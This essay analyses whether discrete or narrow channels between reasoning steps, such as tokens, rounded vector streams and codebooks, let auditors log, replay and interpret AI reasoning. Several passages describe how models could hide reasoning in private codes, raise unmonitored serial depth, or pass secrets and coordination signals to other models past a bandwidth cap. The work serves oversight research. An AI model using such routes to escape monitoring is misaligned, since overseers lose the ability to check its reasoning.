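| Lewis: combinations of few-valued parts | not covered | analog | digital as bits, analog as 256 voltages |
| Haugeland: positive and reliable reading and writing | digital | digital if the clicks are firm | digital for a computer, barely practicable for a person |
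| Maley: analog if a property grows with what it represents | discrete, not analog | discrete and analog | discrete, perhaps also analog |

On an ordinary computer, none of these definitions excludes the rounded stream or distinguishes it from the raw 16-bit stream, so a regulator could not fix the rule by choosing a stricter definition from the list.

Classifying the stream as discrete or digital would not settle whether it serves oversight, because a channel's discreteness does not determine whether people can read it. A printed page of ciphertext uses the same letters as any other page, so it passes every test of discreteness that ordinary print passes, but nobody without the key can read it. Pictures are readable but not discrete on Goodman's account, which treats them as dense. His example was a series of drawings of a standing man in which the man's height varies slightly and another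 height is always possible between any two. Anyone can see that the drawings show a man.

Shannon and Weaver's *Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949) explains why the two questions are separate. It distinguishes the technical problem of how accurately symbols arrive, the semantic problem of how precisely they convey a meaning, and the problem of how effectively that meaning changes what the receiver does. Shannon's definition concerns the technical problem, but the auditor's hardest tasks, understanding the reasoning and detecting misbehaviour, mostly concern the other two.

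### Whether to keep the plain definition

The best reason to keep Shannon's definition is that anyone with the channel's specification can check whether the channel meets it, without running the model or deciding who the reader is. The answer also stays the same when the model's training changes. Maley (2018), in *Clarifying the Continuous and the Discrete*, points out that "continuous" and "discrete" exclude each other, while "analog" and "digital" are not a proper dichotomy. A rule needs terms that sort cases cleanly, as the first pair does. If we built readability into the word "discrete", the claim that text is easy to oversee because it is discrete would become true by definition, and we could no longer use the rounded stream to test it. The drawback of Shannon's definition is that a law based on it alone would exclude almost nothing.

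Under a reader-relative definition, a channel would be discrete for a given reader if that reader reliably sorts whatever arrives into a finite set of classes and treats everything within a class alike. This is closer to what people seem to mean when they call tokens discrete, and it reveals a mismatch that the plain definition hides. If each coordinate of a vector in the rounded stream can stay where it is or move one level up or down, there are about 10^1,954 possible vectors, ignoring coordinates already at the end of their range. An auditing program would log each as a different symbol. But if coordinates have a typical size of 1, each vector differs from the original by at most about 6 per cent, which is less than the error that 4-bit rounding introduced in a model that still worked, so the next step would probably respond to most of them in nearly the same way.

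The word "most" matters because a few of those vectors might have very different effects, and a model could learn to use them. This is the main weakness of the reader-relative definition. To apply it, someone has to measure which differences the receiver responds to, and the result may no longer hold after further training. A developer could also choose a convenient reader, such as the auditing program. That program sorts the rounded stream perfectly, so the stream is discrete for that program, but a person might still be unable to follow it.

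It is better to keep "discrete" in its plain sense and ask separately which differences each reader can detect and which affect the receiver. The channel's specification is enough to determine whether it is discrete, but the other two questions require experiments on the model. A rule that depended on those results would have to specify the readers and how often to repeat the tests.

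## What discreteness gives an auditor

People credit the discreteness of tokens with four advantages: a log can record tokens exactly, the same tokens recur, small errors don't carry over from one token to the next, and sampling interrupts the gradients used in training. The rounded stream has a finite alphabet, like text, but it keeps only some of these advantages, and the raw stream has some of them too.

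### Recording and replaying a run

One vector of the rounded stream fits into 4,096 bytes, so an exact log of 10,000 steps takes about 41 megabytes. An auditor can check whether two logs are identical and store a short cryptographic fingerprint of each log to reveal any later change. If the next step receives only the level numbers, the log is also a complete record of what passed between the steps. The raw stream in a 16-bit format allows all of this too, and needs only twice the space.

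Replay is harder. Feeding logged symbols back into the model is easy, but an auditor may also want to check that the model produced them, which means running the computation again and comparing the results. The results can differ even with text, because computers round after each addition. This means (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers can depend on how many other requests it is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Qwen-3-235B received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it always chose the most probable token.

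Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, again taking the most probable token at each step. When a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model computed in BF16, a common 16-bit format, its accuracy on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero.

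Engineers can remove these differences. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes software that adds numbers in a fixed order, so its outputs are identical to the last bit. *LLM-42* (2026) has a verifier replay recent tokens in fixed-size windows and releases them to the user only after they pass. Adding in a fixed order makes every intermediate number repeatable, so it would also work for unrounded vectors, but it requires the auditor to use the same hardware and software as the developer.

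An auditor using different equipment has to accept some mismatches. For text, Karvonen and colleagues run the model on the logged tokens and use the same random seed to recompute which token it would have drawn at each position. More than 98 per cent match. A mismatch doesn't affect later positions, because the check continues from the logged token.

The same check would almost always fail on the rounded stream, even if the auditor's machine nearly reproduced every coordinate. Suppose each coordinate comes out 0.001 higher or lower on that machine. It changes level if the shift carries it across a cell boundary, which happens with a probability of 0.001/0.0625, or 1.6 per cent. On average, 66 of the 4,096 coordinates change level. If they do so independently, the chance that none changes and the whole symbol matches is less than 1 in 10^28.

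The auditor can compare distances instead. Karvonen and colleagues also tested a method that compresses the activations at each position and measures the distance between the developer's version and the auditor's. It detected that the model's weights had been rounded to 4 bits from two tokens' worth of activations, whereas comparing tokens took about 300. A matching token gives no direct evidence about the computation that produced it, but activations can reveal a discrepancy even when the tokens match. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which considers exact reproduction infeasible, likewise accepts a run within a permitted numerical deviation from a reference model.

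For text, comparing activations can show that the model would compute those activations on that text, but not that the model wrote it. A dishonest provider could have made the text up. This gap exists because the model samples its tokens. In a vector stream without sampling, the earlier vectors determine each new one, so recomputing a vector would also check that the model produced it, within the auditor's tolerance. The rounded stream therefore has no advantage over the raw one for replay, and both may be easier to verify than text.

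### Symbols that come up again

An auditor who wants to know what a symbol does can collect the places where it occurs and look for a pattern, but only if the symbol recurs. With enough occurrences, the auditor can write a dictionary entry for it or check whether it occurs more often in runs that ended in misbehaviour.

Suppose the auditor has logs of 10^13 steps. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token occurs 10^8 times on average. Token frequencies vary widely in practice, but a token 10,000 times rarer than average would still occur 10,000 times.

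For whole vectors, the relevant quantity is *collision entropy*,

$$H_2 = -\log_2 \sum_i p_i^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of symbol $i$. The sum is the probability that two independent draws give the same symbol. If the vectors have 200 bits of collision entropy, this probability is $2^{-200}$, and among $n = 10^{13}$ independent vectors the expected number of matching pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,2^{-200} \approx 3 \times 10^{-35}.$$

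The auditor would almost certainly have 10^13 different symbols, each seen once, so a dictionary of them would be no shorter than the log. The auditor could expect a repeat in a log of this length only if the collision entropy were below about 85 bits.

Nobody has measured this quantity for a real vector stream, but 200 bits is a plausible guess for a channel with a capacity of 32,768 bits. Kuratov and colleagues got more than 2,000 bits through a single vector, although they had optimized it for that purpose. The assumption of independence is less safe. Many users send the same prompts, and a deterministic model produces the same vectors from the same input. Some vectors might also be common for other reasons. If a single "nothing to report" vector made up 1 per cent of all steps, the collision entropy could be no higher than 13.3 bits, even if the vectors in the other 99 per cent never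 repeated. An auditor could learn what the common vector does and still know nothing about the rest.

The values of single coordinates do recur. Each coordinate has only 256 levels, so in 10^13 steps each level occurs about 4 × 10^10 times on average. The auditor could compile a dictionary with an entry for every level of every coordinate. It would have about a million entries, ten times as many as the token vocabulary, but the individual entries may not mean anything.

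One reason is that the coordinate axes can be arbitrary. A developer can rotate all the vectors in a stream and build the reverse rotation into the next step. Apart from rounding, the model then computes exactly what it did before, but every coordinate is now a mixture of the old ones. If coordinate 17 had stood for "the user is lying", that information would now be spread over thousands of coordinates. Training can also produce such mixtures unintentionally, because a network can represent more concepts than it has coordinates by giving each concept its own combination of them (*superposition*). An auditor can then count exactly how often coordinate 17 is at level 149 but learn little about what the vectors represent, just as someone who counts how often the third letter of a word is *e* learns little about the subject of the text.

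Without exact repeats, the auditor can still group vectors that lie close together and count the groups. This also works on raw vectors, but the auditor has to choose how close the vectors in a group must be, and another auditor might choose differently. Text needs no such choice, because each step is already one of 100,000 tokens. Counting exact repeats therefore requires an alphabet that is small compared with the log. For each symbol to appear 100 times on average in 10^13 steps, the alphabet can have at most 10^11 symbols. That is a million times larger than the token vocabulary but vastly smaller than the alphabet of the rounded stream.

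### Removing small errors

Early telephone engineers found that rounding protects a signal from noise. In a long digital line, a repeater identifies each symbol and transmits a fresh copy, which removes any noise too weak to cause a misidentification. An amplifier in an analog line boosts the noise along with the speech. Some defenders of tokens argue that sampling protects reasoning in the same way, because the next forward pass starts from the clean embedding of one token. A vector stream passes errors on, and no one can tell which part of a slightly wrong vector is the mistake.

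*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) formalizes this argument. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, a disturbance too small to change which token scores highest has no effect on the chain of tokens. How large such a disturbance can be depends on the gap between the two highest scores. When the top token has a probability of 0.99, the gap is at least $\log(0.99/0.01) \approx 4.6$, but at a probability of 0.6 the guaranteed gap is only 0.4.

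For a chain of $M$ vectors of $d$ coordinates, with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate at each step, they give the expected squared error as

$$\frac{1 - L^{2M}}{1 - L^2}\, d\sigma^2,$$

where $L$ limits how much one step can magnify a difference in its input. (Because $L$ is only a limit, the formula is properly an upper bound.) With $L = 1.1$, the error after 100 steps could be about 900 million times the noise added in one step. With $L = 0.9$, however, it never exceeds 5.3 times that noise. Zou and colleagues say that error still accumulates when steps are stable, which is true, but if $L$ is below 1 it soon levels off. The argument for repeaters is therefore strong only if the steps magnify differences, and that depends on training.

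They also tested the idea on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the model that wrote out its reasoning stayed flat as they added noise, then fell sharply. The accuracy of a Coconut model, which passes vectors, began to decline with the slightest noise. On ProsQA, which rewards exploring several routes to an answer, Coconut stayed fairly stable. In a similar test on Llama-3.2-1B, *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that letting a latent-reasoning model write some explicit tokens made it clearly more robust than Coconut.

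The design of the GPT-2 comparison partly determines its result. Zou and colleagues added noise to the vectors that carry the Coconut model's reasoning. In the version that writes out its reasoning, they added the noise just before the model chose a token, where the choice could remove it. The experiment confirms that choosing a token filters noise, but it doesn't show how much such noise arises in ordinary use.

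#### Why fine rounding is a poor repeater

A telephone repeater can restore a signal by rounding because the sender transmitted one of the permitted levels and noise moved it only slightly. In the rounded stream, the next step receives exact levels but computes new numbers from them. These can fall anywhere between the permitted levels, so rounding them does not recover an earlier, correct value.

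As in the replay example, an error of size $\delta$ changes a coordinate's level with probability $\delta/\Delta$, where Δ is the step size. When it does, the coordinate moves by a full Δ. The average change is therefore still $\delta$, while the average squared change rises from $\delta^2$ to

$$\frac{\delta}{\Delta}\,\Delta^2 = \delta\Delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.001$ and $\Delta = 0.0625$, rounding removes the error from 98.4 per cent of the coordinates but makes it much larger in the rest, so the root-mean-square error rises from 0.001 to about 0.008. To get the benefit of a repeater, the developer would have to train the model to produce numbers close to the middle of each cell.

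The permitted symbols have to be far apart for a channel to remove small errors, but there can still be a great many of them. If each of 4,096 coordinates is only positive or negative, a standard result in coding theory guarantees a set of about 2^2,000 vectors in which any two differ in at least 450 coordinates. A receiver that knows the set can correct more than 200 wrong signs in any vector. Such a channel would remove small errors very reliably while carrying 2,000 bits per step, about as much as 120 tokens, and an auditor would never see the same symbol twice. The rounded stream removes errors poorly because it uses every combination of levels, so some of its symbols differ by only one level in one coordinate.

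#### Tokens make errors too

Selecting a token filters out small numerical errors only when the top choice is clear. Yuan and colleagues found cases where it amplified them instead. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent, so it wrote "know". In another run on the same question, the same model gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent, so it wrote "have", and the two texts diverged from there. Such differences changed the length of some answers by up to 9,000 tokens.

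Sampling at random also adds noise, because a model that gives "yes" a 60 per cent probability continues from "no" in many of its runs. A wrong token then affects everything that follows it. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (Li and Duan, 2026) studies how errors grow in reasoning that generates one item after another, including chains of thought. They measure stability by an amplification factor that can grow exponentially with the number of steps. But they prove, for the transformer they analyse, that training leads to a solution in which this factor decays, so that errors nearly vanish even over arbitrarily many steps. To encourage this, they propose, among other methods, training the model with rounding in place, which makes each step less sensitive to changes in its input. The rounded stream could benefit from such training even though its rounding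 doesn't remove errors directly.

Being able to locate a mistake may matter more to an auditor than the number of mistakes. Where two texts first differ, the auditor can see that one run wrote "know" and the other "have", force one run to use the other word, and watch what changes. Two logs of the rounded stream from different machines would probably differ from the first vector, where about 66 coordinates would have moved by one level for no important reason.

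### Training through a rounded channel

Models learn by *gradients*, which measure how a small change in each number would change the final error. When a model picks a token, a small change in the probabilities usually leaves the choice the same and occasionally switches it to another token. The final error therefore has no useful gradient with respect to the numbers that led to the choice. Developers get around this with reinforcement learning, which has the model generate whole texts and makes the successful ones more likely.

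A vector stream lets the gradient of the final error pass back through every step and adjust each coordinate of each message. Training can then turn the messages into whatever private code gives the best answers, even if that code doesn't resemble human language. Reinforcement learning can also distort text, but its signal is much cruder. This is presumably why some proposed rules forbid backpropagation, the method for computing these gradients, through a channel that auditors rely on.

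It might seem that rounding restores the barrier, since its gradient is zero almost everywhere. But developers can get past it with the method that *QATFactory* used, the *straight-through estimator*. In place of the rounded value $q(z)$, the model computes

$$z + \mathrm{sg}\big(q(z) - z\big),$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ tells the training procedure to treat what is in the brackets as a constant. The two copies of $z$ cancel, so the next step receives exactly $q(z)$. But when the procedure works out the gradient, it ignores the bracket and finds that the expression changes one for one with $z$. With the coordinate from the earlier example, the next step computes with 1.34375, and the gradient passes back to 1.37 as if no rounding had taken place.

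This gradient is only slightly wrong for the rounded stream, because rounding never moves a coordinate within the range by more than 0.03125. The finer the rounding, the more the stream trains like a raw vector stream. Developers can apply the same method to tokens, for instance by treating the embedding of the chosen token as the average of all embeddings weighted by their probabilities. But that average may be far from the embedding the model used, so the gradient is less reliable.

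A small set of symbols therefore makes training by gradients less accurate but doesn't prevent it. An auditor can't tell from the symbols whether gradients passed through the channel, because that depends on how the developer trained the model.

### Small codebooks

If whole vectors almost never repeat, a developer could make them repeat by allowing only a few. The developer would replace each vector the model computes with one from a *codebook*, a finite list of whole vectors called codes. Researchers have tried this inside language models to see whether the codes mean anything.

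In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) added codebooks after the attention heads or the small networks in each layer of trained transformers, then trained the models further using the straight-through estimator. Each codebook typically had 10,000 codes. The model compared its activation vector with all of them and passed on the sum of the $k$ most similar, with $k$ between 1 and 128. Specifying one code takes at most 14 bits and specifying eight takes 91, while a vector of 1,024 coordinates takes 4,096 bits even at 4 bits per coordinate.

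In their cleanest test, Tamkin and colleagues trained a model on strings of digits generated by an imaginary machine with 100 states, each of which could be followed by any of ten others. Individual codes came to represent individual states. Used as a detector for "the machine is in state 42" and the like, a code was right 97.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best single neuron. When the researchers swapped the codes for one state with those for another, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to the new state. But the model they analysed, with $k = 1$, produced valid transitions only 63.7 per cent of the time, compared with 96.8 per cent without codebooks. Raising $k$ to 128, which is also the number of coordinates in each layer, brought this back to 95.8 per cent.

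They also trained a language model with 410 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. With $k = 8$ in the attention heads, it predicted 46.7 per cent of next tokens correctly, about as many as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. Without codebooks, the figure was 50.5 per cent. Some codes responded to months of the year or to names beginning with B. Activating the codes for football raised the share of generated texts about football from 7.5 to 95 per cent. But in its summary of the work, Stanford AI Lab concedes that many codes in this larger model look uninterpretable at a glance. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) criticizes the method for slowing the model down and relying mostly on qualitative judgements of what the codes mean.

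Unlike a level of a single coordinate in the rounded stream, a code is a whole direction in the vector space that training has chosen, and it is either present or absent. A concept spread over a hundred coordinates can therefore have its own code, even though no single coordinate would reveal it. A small alphabet alone doesn't make symbols meaningful, since each coordinate has only 256 levels, an even smaller alphabet than the codes have.

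The model as a whole was not a narrow channel either. It had 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, and at 91 bits per codebook, its 384 codebooks could together carry almost 35,000 bits per token, slightly more than the rounded stream. Tamkin and colleagues saw codes recur because they looked at each codebook separately. In another version, they divided each vector into 16 pieces and gave each piece its own codebook. This raised accuracy in the small networks from 42.5 to 48.5 per cent, although part of the gain came from a higher learning rate. If a developer kept dividing until each piece was one coordinate with 256 codes, the result would be the rounded stream.

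Later work has had mixed results. *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) examined codebooks in a system that learns to play Crafter, a survival game. The codes were inconsistent, several could stand for the same thing, and they did little to separate concepts. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) had more success with language. In one model, the word "entertainment" got one code in negative reviews and another in positive reviews. The first code was 91 per cent associated with negative reviews, and the second was 97 per cent associated with positive ones. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, though, the average purity of the codes was between 0.60 and 0.76, which is above chance but far from one meaning per code.

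*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) builds a codebook of reusable symbols for latent reasoning and, unlike the others, trains it so that a decoder can recover the original reasoning from the symbols. Any meaning the symbols keep is therefore due to that training objective as well as to their small number.

Some researchers claim that codebooks offer more than readable codes. *Interpretable by AI Mother Tongue* (2025) says that turning a model's vectors into a finite set of symbols makes its internal state "countable and traceable". Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, goes further and says that this turns hidden content into "auditable statistical objects", which an auditor could use to detect secret coordination between AI systems. The reasoning is that if two inputs both produce symbol 5, this is a definite claim that they are alike in some respect, which anyone can test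 by counting. Liu accepts that symbol 5 has no meaning in itself and that someone has to find out what it correlates with.

The claim about counting is right in principle, but the evidence for it is thin. Liu attached a codebook of eight codes to V-JEPA 2, a model that learns from video by predicting hidden parts of it, and used 48 videos of five activities. Only five codes remained in use. Liu labelled each video with the most common code across its 1,568 positions, and code 5 was the most frequent label for every activity. Practically all archery videos got it, as did about 90 per cent of bowling videos and 70 per cent of marching videos. Each activity had at most ten videos, so archery and bowling differ by a single video, which could easily be chance. Liu reports a p-value of about 0.0001 for that comparison, which is hard to explain unless the test counted the same videos more than once.

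The codes in this experiment also ran alongside the model, and no part of it received them as input. Liu correctly calls the sequence of symbols a complete record of what passed through the bottleneck, but V-JEPA 2's own vectors didn't have to pass through it. An auditor who added such a codebook to a working vector stream would get a log of a few recurring symbols, while the next step would still receive the full vectors. The log would be complete only if the codes replaced the vectors, and the model would then have to work with only the information the codes can carry.

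## What low bandwidth gives an auditor

A codebook allows only a few symbols, so the symbols recur and the channel is narrow. The rounded stream is discrete but not narrow, since one step can carry 32,768 bits, compared with 16.6 for a token. A narrow channel also helps an auditor because it caps the information that can pass, leaves less to inspect, and can force a model to spread long reasoning over many visible steps. The case for monitoring chains of thought relies mostly on those visible steps, and low bandwidth alone doesn't guarantee them.

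### A cap that holds whatever the symbols mean

A channel that carries $B$ bits per step can pass at most $nB$ bits in $n$ steps, so the receiver can use it to distinguish at most $2^{nB}$ cases. The auditor can calculate this limit without knowing what any symbol means or trusting the sender. The limit holds even if the model has replaced English with a private code.

A model with access to a gigabyte of confidential data might send it as text to a second model outside the secure system. If the data can't be compressed, sending all 8 billion bits takes at least 482 million tokens, or about 112 days at 50 tokens per second. The rounded stream could carry the same data in about 244,000 steps, or 81 minutes at 50 steps per second.

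The cap doesn't stop small secrets from getting through. A 256-bit encryption key fits into 16 tokens, and a signal to begin an agreed plan needs only one bit. The cap also has to cover every route that information can take. It does so if two models exchange nothing but text. Inside a single model, however, the attention cache carries activations alongside the tokens, so the cap of 16.6 bits per step limits only what passes from the late layers back to the first one.

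### Less material to inspect

Ten thousand tokens take up about 21 kilobytes, compared with 41 megabytes for the same number of steps of the rounded stream. A person could read the tokens in roughly half an hour, but this is useful mainly because they are words. If the model instead passed one number per step, rounded to one of 100,000 levels, the log would be just as short, but a person could read all of it without learning anything.

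A small alphabet allows exhaustive testing, whether or not its symbols have meaning. At a step that looks important, an auditor can rerun the model with each of the 100,000 symbols it might have sent and see which would have changed the outcome. This works for tokens and for single numbers. The rounded stream has about 10^9,864 alternatives per step, so the auditor can try only a tiny sample and hope that the rest behave similarly. The method soon becomes impractical for text too, since two consecutive tokens already have ten billion combinations.

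### How to measure hidden reasoning

A forward pass does an enormous amount of work, mostly in parallel. It can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence, each using the result of the one before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this using circuit depth, a concept from the theory of computation.

The depth of a computation is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output, where each operation either combines two numbers, as addition does, or transforms a single number. Operations that can run side by side don't lengthen this path. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only three, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Adding $n$ numbers has a depth of $\log_2 n$, rounded up.

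Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero. This has a depth of 2.
- Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds the products (2) and replaces a negative result with zero (1). This has a depth of 4.
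- The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds the products (2), for a depth of 3.

The total depth is 9. If both hidden layers had 4,096 units, the network would do about 700,000 times as many multiplications, but its depth would rise only to 29, because each large sum would take 12 rounds of addition instead of 2.

Strictly, a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The definition limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a lookup table of all possible answers would make every computation look shallow. Nobody can search all the permitted circuits, so published figures are upper bounds calculated from a model's known design.

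For the smallest of the Gemma 3 models that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed, an open model from Google with one billion parameters, the sum is manageable. Of its 26 layers, 22 attend only to nearby tokens and have a depth of 169 each. The other four attend to the whole text and have a depth of 181 each at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Looking up a token's embedding adds 19, and turning the top vector into scores for the next token adds 29:

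$$22 \times 169 + 4 \times 181 + 19 + 29 = 4{,}490.$$

The 27-billion-parameter version reaches a depth of 11,662 at its own maximum length, so 27 times as many parameters give only 2.6 times the depth. According to Redwood Research, which counts operations slightly differently, no open model that writes out its reasoning exceeds 17,000.

#### From one pass to a whole chain of thought

These figures describe one forward pass. To get the *opaque* serial depth of a longer computation, the auditor marks the points that people can interpret and ends each path at the first one it reaches. If all tokens count as interpretable, the opaque depth of a 10,000-token chain of thought equals the depth of its deepest single pass. The attention cache doesn't change this, because it provides no path from higher layers back to lower ones.

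If the model feeds back a vector that nobody can interpret, the path continues from the top layer to the bottom one and through the whole network again. The depths of the passes then add up. For $L$ layers, vectors of $D$ coordinates, a text of $T$ positions and $T_{\text{cot}}$ steps of latent reasoning, the depth grows in proportion to

$$L \, T_{\text{cot}} (\log T + \log D).$$

With three latent steps, the one-billion-parameter Gemma would reach about 13,500, more than the largest version reaches when it writes text. With a thousand steps, it would reach about 4.5 million. A layer that keeps a running state and passes it only to the same layer at the next position has a much smaller effect, because each new position adds one stage to the path, whereas vector feedback adds an entire forward pass.

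Depth matters because, under widely believed but unproven conjectures, certain planning problems have efficient solutions but no shallow circuits. To solve such a problem, a model has to pass an intermediate result back to its first layer after a few thousand dependent operations and continue from there. If it can pass back only one token at a time, an intermediate result of 500 bits takes at least 31 tokens. A narrow channel therefore forces the model to produce many intermediate symbols, though they need not be readable.

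A model can also become deeper without any channel becoming wider. If a looped transformer runs all its layers four times before each token, its opaque depth quadruples, but it still outputs 16.6 bits per token. This may be why OpenAI answered concerns about Astra with a statement about depth. Redwood Research quotes Pachocki as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Redwood Research thinks Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, since those may have been shallower than GPT-4.

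### The judgement that the calculation needs

An auditor can't calculate opaque serial depth without first deciding which points are interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that decision to the user. For a thousand steps of a model as deep as the smallest Gemma, the opaque depth is 4,490 if the symbols it passes are interpretable and about 4.5 million if they aren't. Both figures stay the same whether each symbol carries 16.6 bits or 32,768 bits.

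Low bandwidth therefore can't replace the judgement about whether a channel is interpretable. A channel of one number per step is as narrow as text, but an auditor who can't interpret the numbers should still assign it the larger depth. Redwood Research considers the alternative of defining a bottleneck purely by its number of bits, but this would leave open whether an auditor can interpret what passes through it.

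The judgement can affect how transparent a model is considered to be, as with Google's DiffusionGemma. The model starts from a noisy draft and revises many tokens at once over several steps, passing vectors from step to step along with the draft. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) analyses its opaque serial depth and concludes that it keeps most of the transparency benefits of ordinary written reasoning. Redwood Research, however, lists the model among the designs that substantially increase that depth, because its training never clearly tied the vectors to material humans can understand.

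The two verdicts differ over whether being able to decode the vectors is enough. Redwood Research thinks the decoding work is worthwhile but predicts it will become less effective as models grow. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* also warns that a different design or a large amount of reinforcement learning could make a future model's vectors much more opaque.

### Two thousand tokens or one vector

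One rounded vector can hold about as much information as 2,000 tokens of text. Reasoning models often write more than that, and a chain of 10,000 tokens can hold as much as five vectors. The total capacity of text therefore isn't small, but using it takes many steps.

The rounded vector stream passes far more bits than text for the same amount of serial computation. If the longest path through a forward pass has 4,490 operations, text passes one bit for every 270 operations on that path, while the rounded stream passes 7.3 bits for every operation. To get 32,768 bits back to its first layer, a model that writes text needs about 1,970 passes and leaves a symbol after each, whereas a model that passes vectors needs one pass and leaves one symbol.

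This makes a limit on total bits a poor substitute for readable symbols. For a fixed total, narrower steps allow more hidden reasoning, unless people can read what passes between them. Under a limit equal to the capacity of 10,000 tokens, a developer could use five vectors with 256 levels per coordinate, for an opaque depth of about 22,000. Keeping only the sign of each coordinate would allow 40 vectors and a depth of about 180,000. Passing one unreadable number per step would allow 10,000 steps and a depth of 45 million.

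In one sense, the vectors may also contain no new information. If nothing in the run is random, the prompt and the model's weights determine every vector, and anyone who had both could recompute it. The vectors still save computation, because a wide channel lets the next step start from a finished result instead of deriving it again. The number of bits therefore matters mainly in relation to the computation needed to produce them.

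### What Coconut gained from its vectors

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) used a method called Coconut to test whether a language model could reason better without the bottleneck. The paper argued that most words in a chain of thought only keep the text fluent, while a few require difficult planning. The researchers first trained GPT-2 on written solutions, then removed the written steps in stages, starting from the beginning, and put one or two vectors in place of each. Training rewarded the vectors only for helping the model predict the text that came after them, not for resembling the text they replaced.

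They also tested two versions that went through the same training stages but had no vectors. One had a fixed "pause" token in place of each vector, and the other had nothing there.

| Version | School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | Logic with many routes (ProsQA), % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Same training, pause tokens | 24.1 | 96.6 |
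| Same training, nothing added | 21.6 | 95.5 |

Hao and colleagues attribute the ProsQA result to the vectors' ability to hold several options at once. To check this, they made the model continue in words after one or two vectors. In one problem, which uses invented words, the most likely option after one vector was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After two, it was "rorpus", on a different branch, with a probability of 0.87. A model that had written "lempus" would probably have stayed on the wrong branch.

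The pause-token result makes this explanation less convincing. A channel that always carries the same symbol carries zero bits, yet the version with pause tokens scored within half a point of Coconut. Nearly all of the advantage over written reasoning on ProsQA must have come from how Hao and colleagues trained the model.

The vectors did help on the mathematics problems, where Coconut scored ten points higher than the version with pause tokens. This comparison can't show how many bits Coconut needed for the gain, because the vectors also let it build a deeper chain of computation. Written reasoning still scored higher, using an average of 25 tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, so those tokens could carry at most 390 bits. If Hao and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 coordinates, Coconut's six vectors could carry almost 74,000 bits at 16 bits per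 coordinate, about 190 times as much.

### What the full-bandwidth transformer gained

Wang and colleagues tested vector feedback on a larger scale and kept the text as well. Their models have a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens, so each token can carry about 16.6 bits. The vector that accompanies each token has 1,536 coordinates, which adds 24,576 bits at 16 bits per coordinate. Together they can carry about 1,500 times as many bits back to the first layer as the token alone.

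Feedback normally slows training because each position can be processed only after the one before. Wang and colleagues avoided this by processing the whole text at once, moving each top-layer vector one position to the right, combining it with the token there and processing everything again. They did this only for some of the training data, mostly towards the end. Models trained with at most two passes became unstable when the feedback went on for longer. Giving 3 per cent of the batches a third pass kept the feedback stable, even over 1,000 passes.

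The finished model can run with the feedback on or off, so one can measure what the wider channel contributes with the weights held fixed. The gains were modest for a channel with 1,500 times the capacity. In a version trained on 400 billion tokens and then taught to follow instructions, switching the feedback on raised the score on GSM8K from 68.1 to 70.7 per cent, and on MATH-500, a harder mathematics test, from 45.4 to 49.0. Two programming scores rose by about one point each. In a second version, trained on as much data with less computation, switching it on lowered the MATH-500 score from 46.0 to 45.4.

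Before instruction tuning, the model often wrote shorter reasoning with the feedback on, which is a problem for an auditor who relies on seeing many steps. The effect was weaker after instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect that the example solutions, which ordinary models had written in full, taught the model to write everything out again.

#### Whether the model used the hidden route

Wang and colleagues point out that feedback doesn't increase the total serial depth of generating a text, which is roughly the number of tokens times the number of layers in either case. The *opaque* depth does increase. In an ordinary transformer, every path of that length goes through the tokens, while here a second path goes through the vectors alone. For the depth of one pass, Redwood Research gives the approximation

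$$L\,(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the width of the vectors and $S$ the length of the text, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 24 layers, 1,536 coordinates and 8,192 tokens, this comes to about 1,800. Over 1,000 tokens, the hidden path is therefore about 1.8 million operations long, roughly 100 times the depth of the deepest open model that reasons in text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes monitoring harder.

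Another of their experiments suggests that the model barely used most of this depth. They took four solutions to mathematics problems, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to reconstruct the cached activations from the text without processing it one token at a time. Three parallel passes came within about 1.2 per cent of the original values. The most likely next token was the same with the reconstructed cache as with the original at 99.88 per cent of positions.

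Three passes, with a combined depth of about 5,300, nearly reproduced what the model had computed in a chain of 420. This may be because the model never trained with more than three passes, so it had little chance to learn longer hidden computations. Reinforcement learning with the feedback on might teach it to use them.

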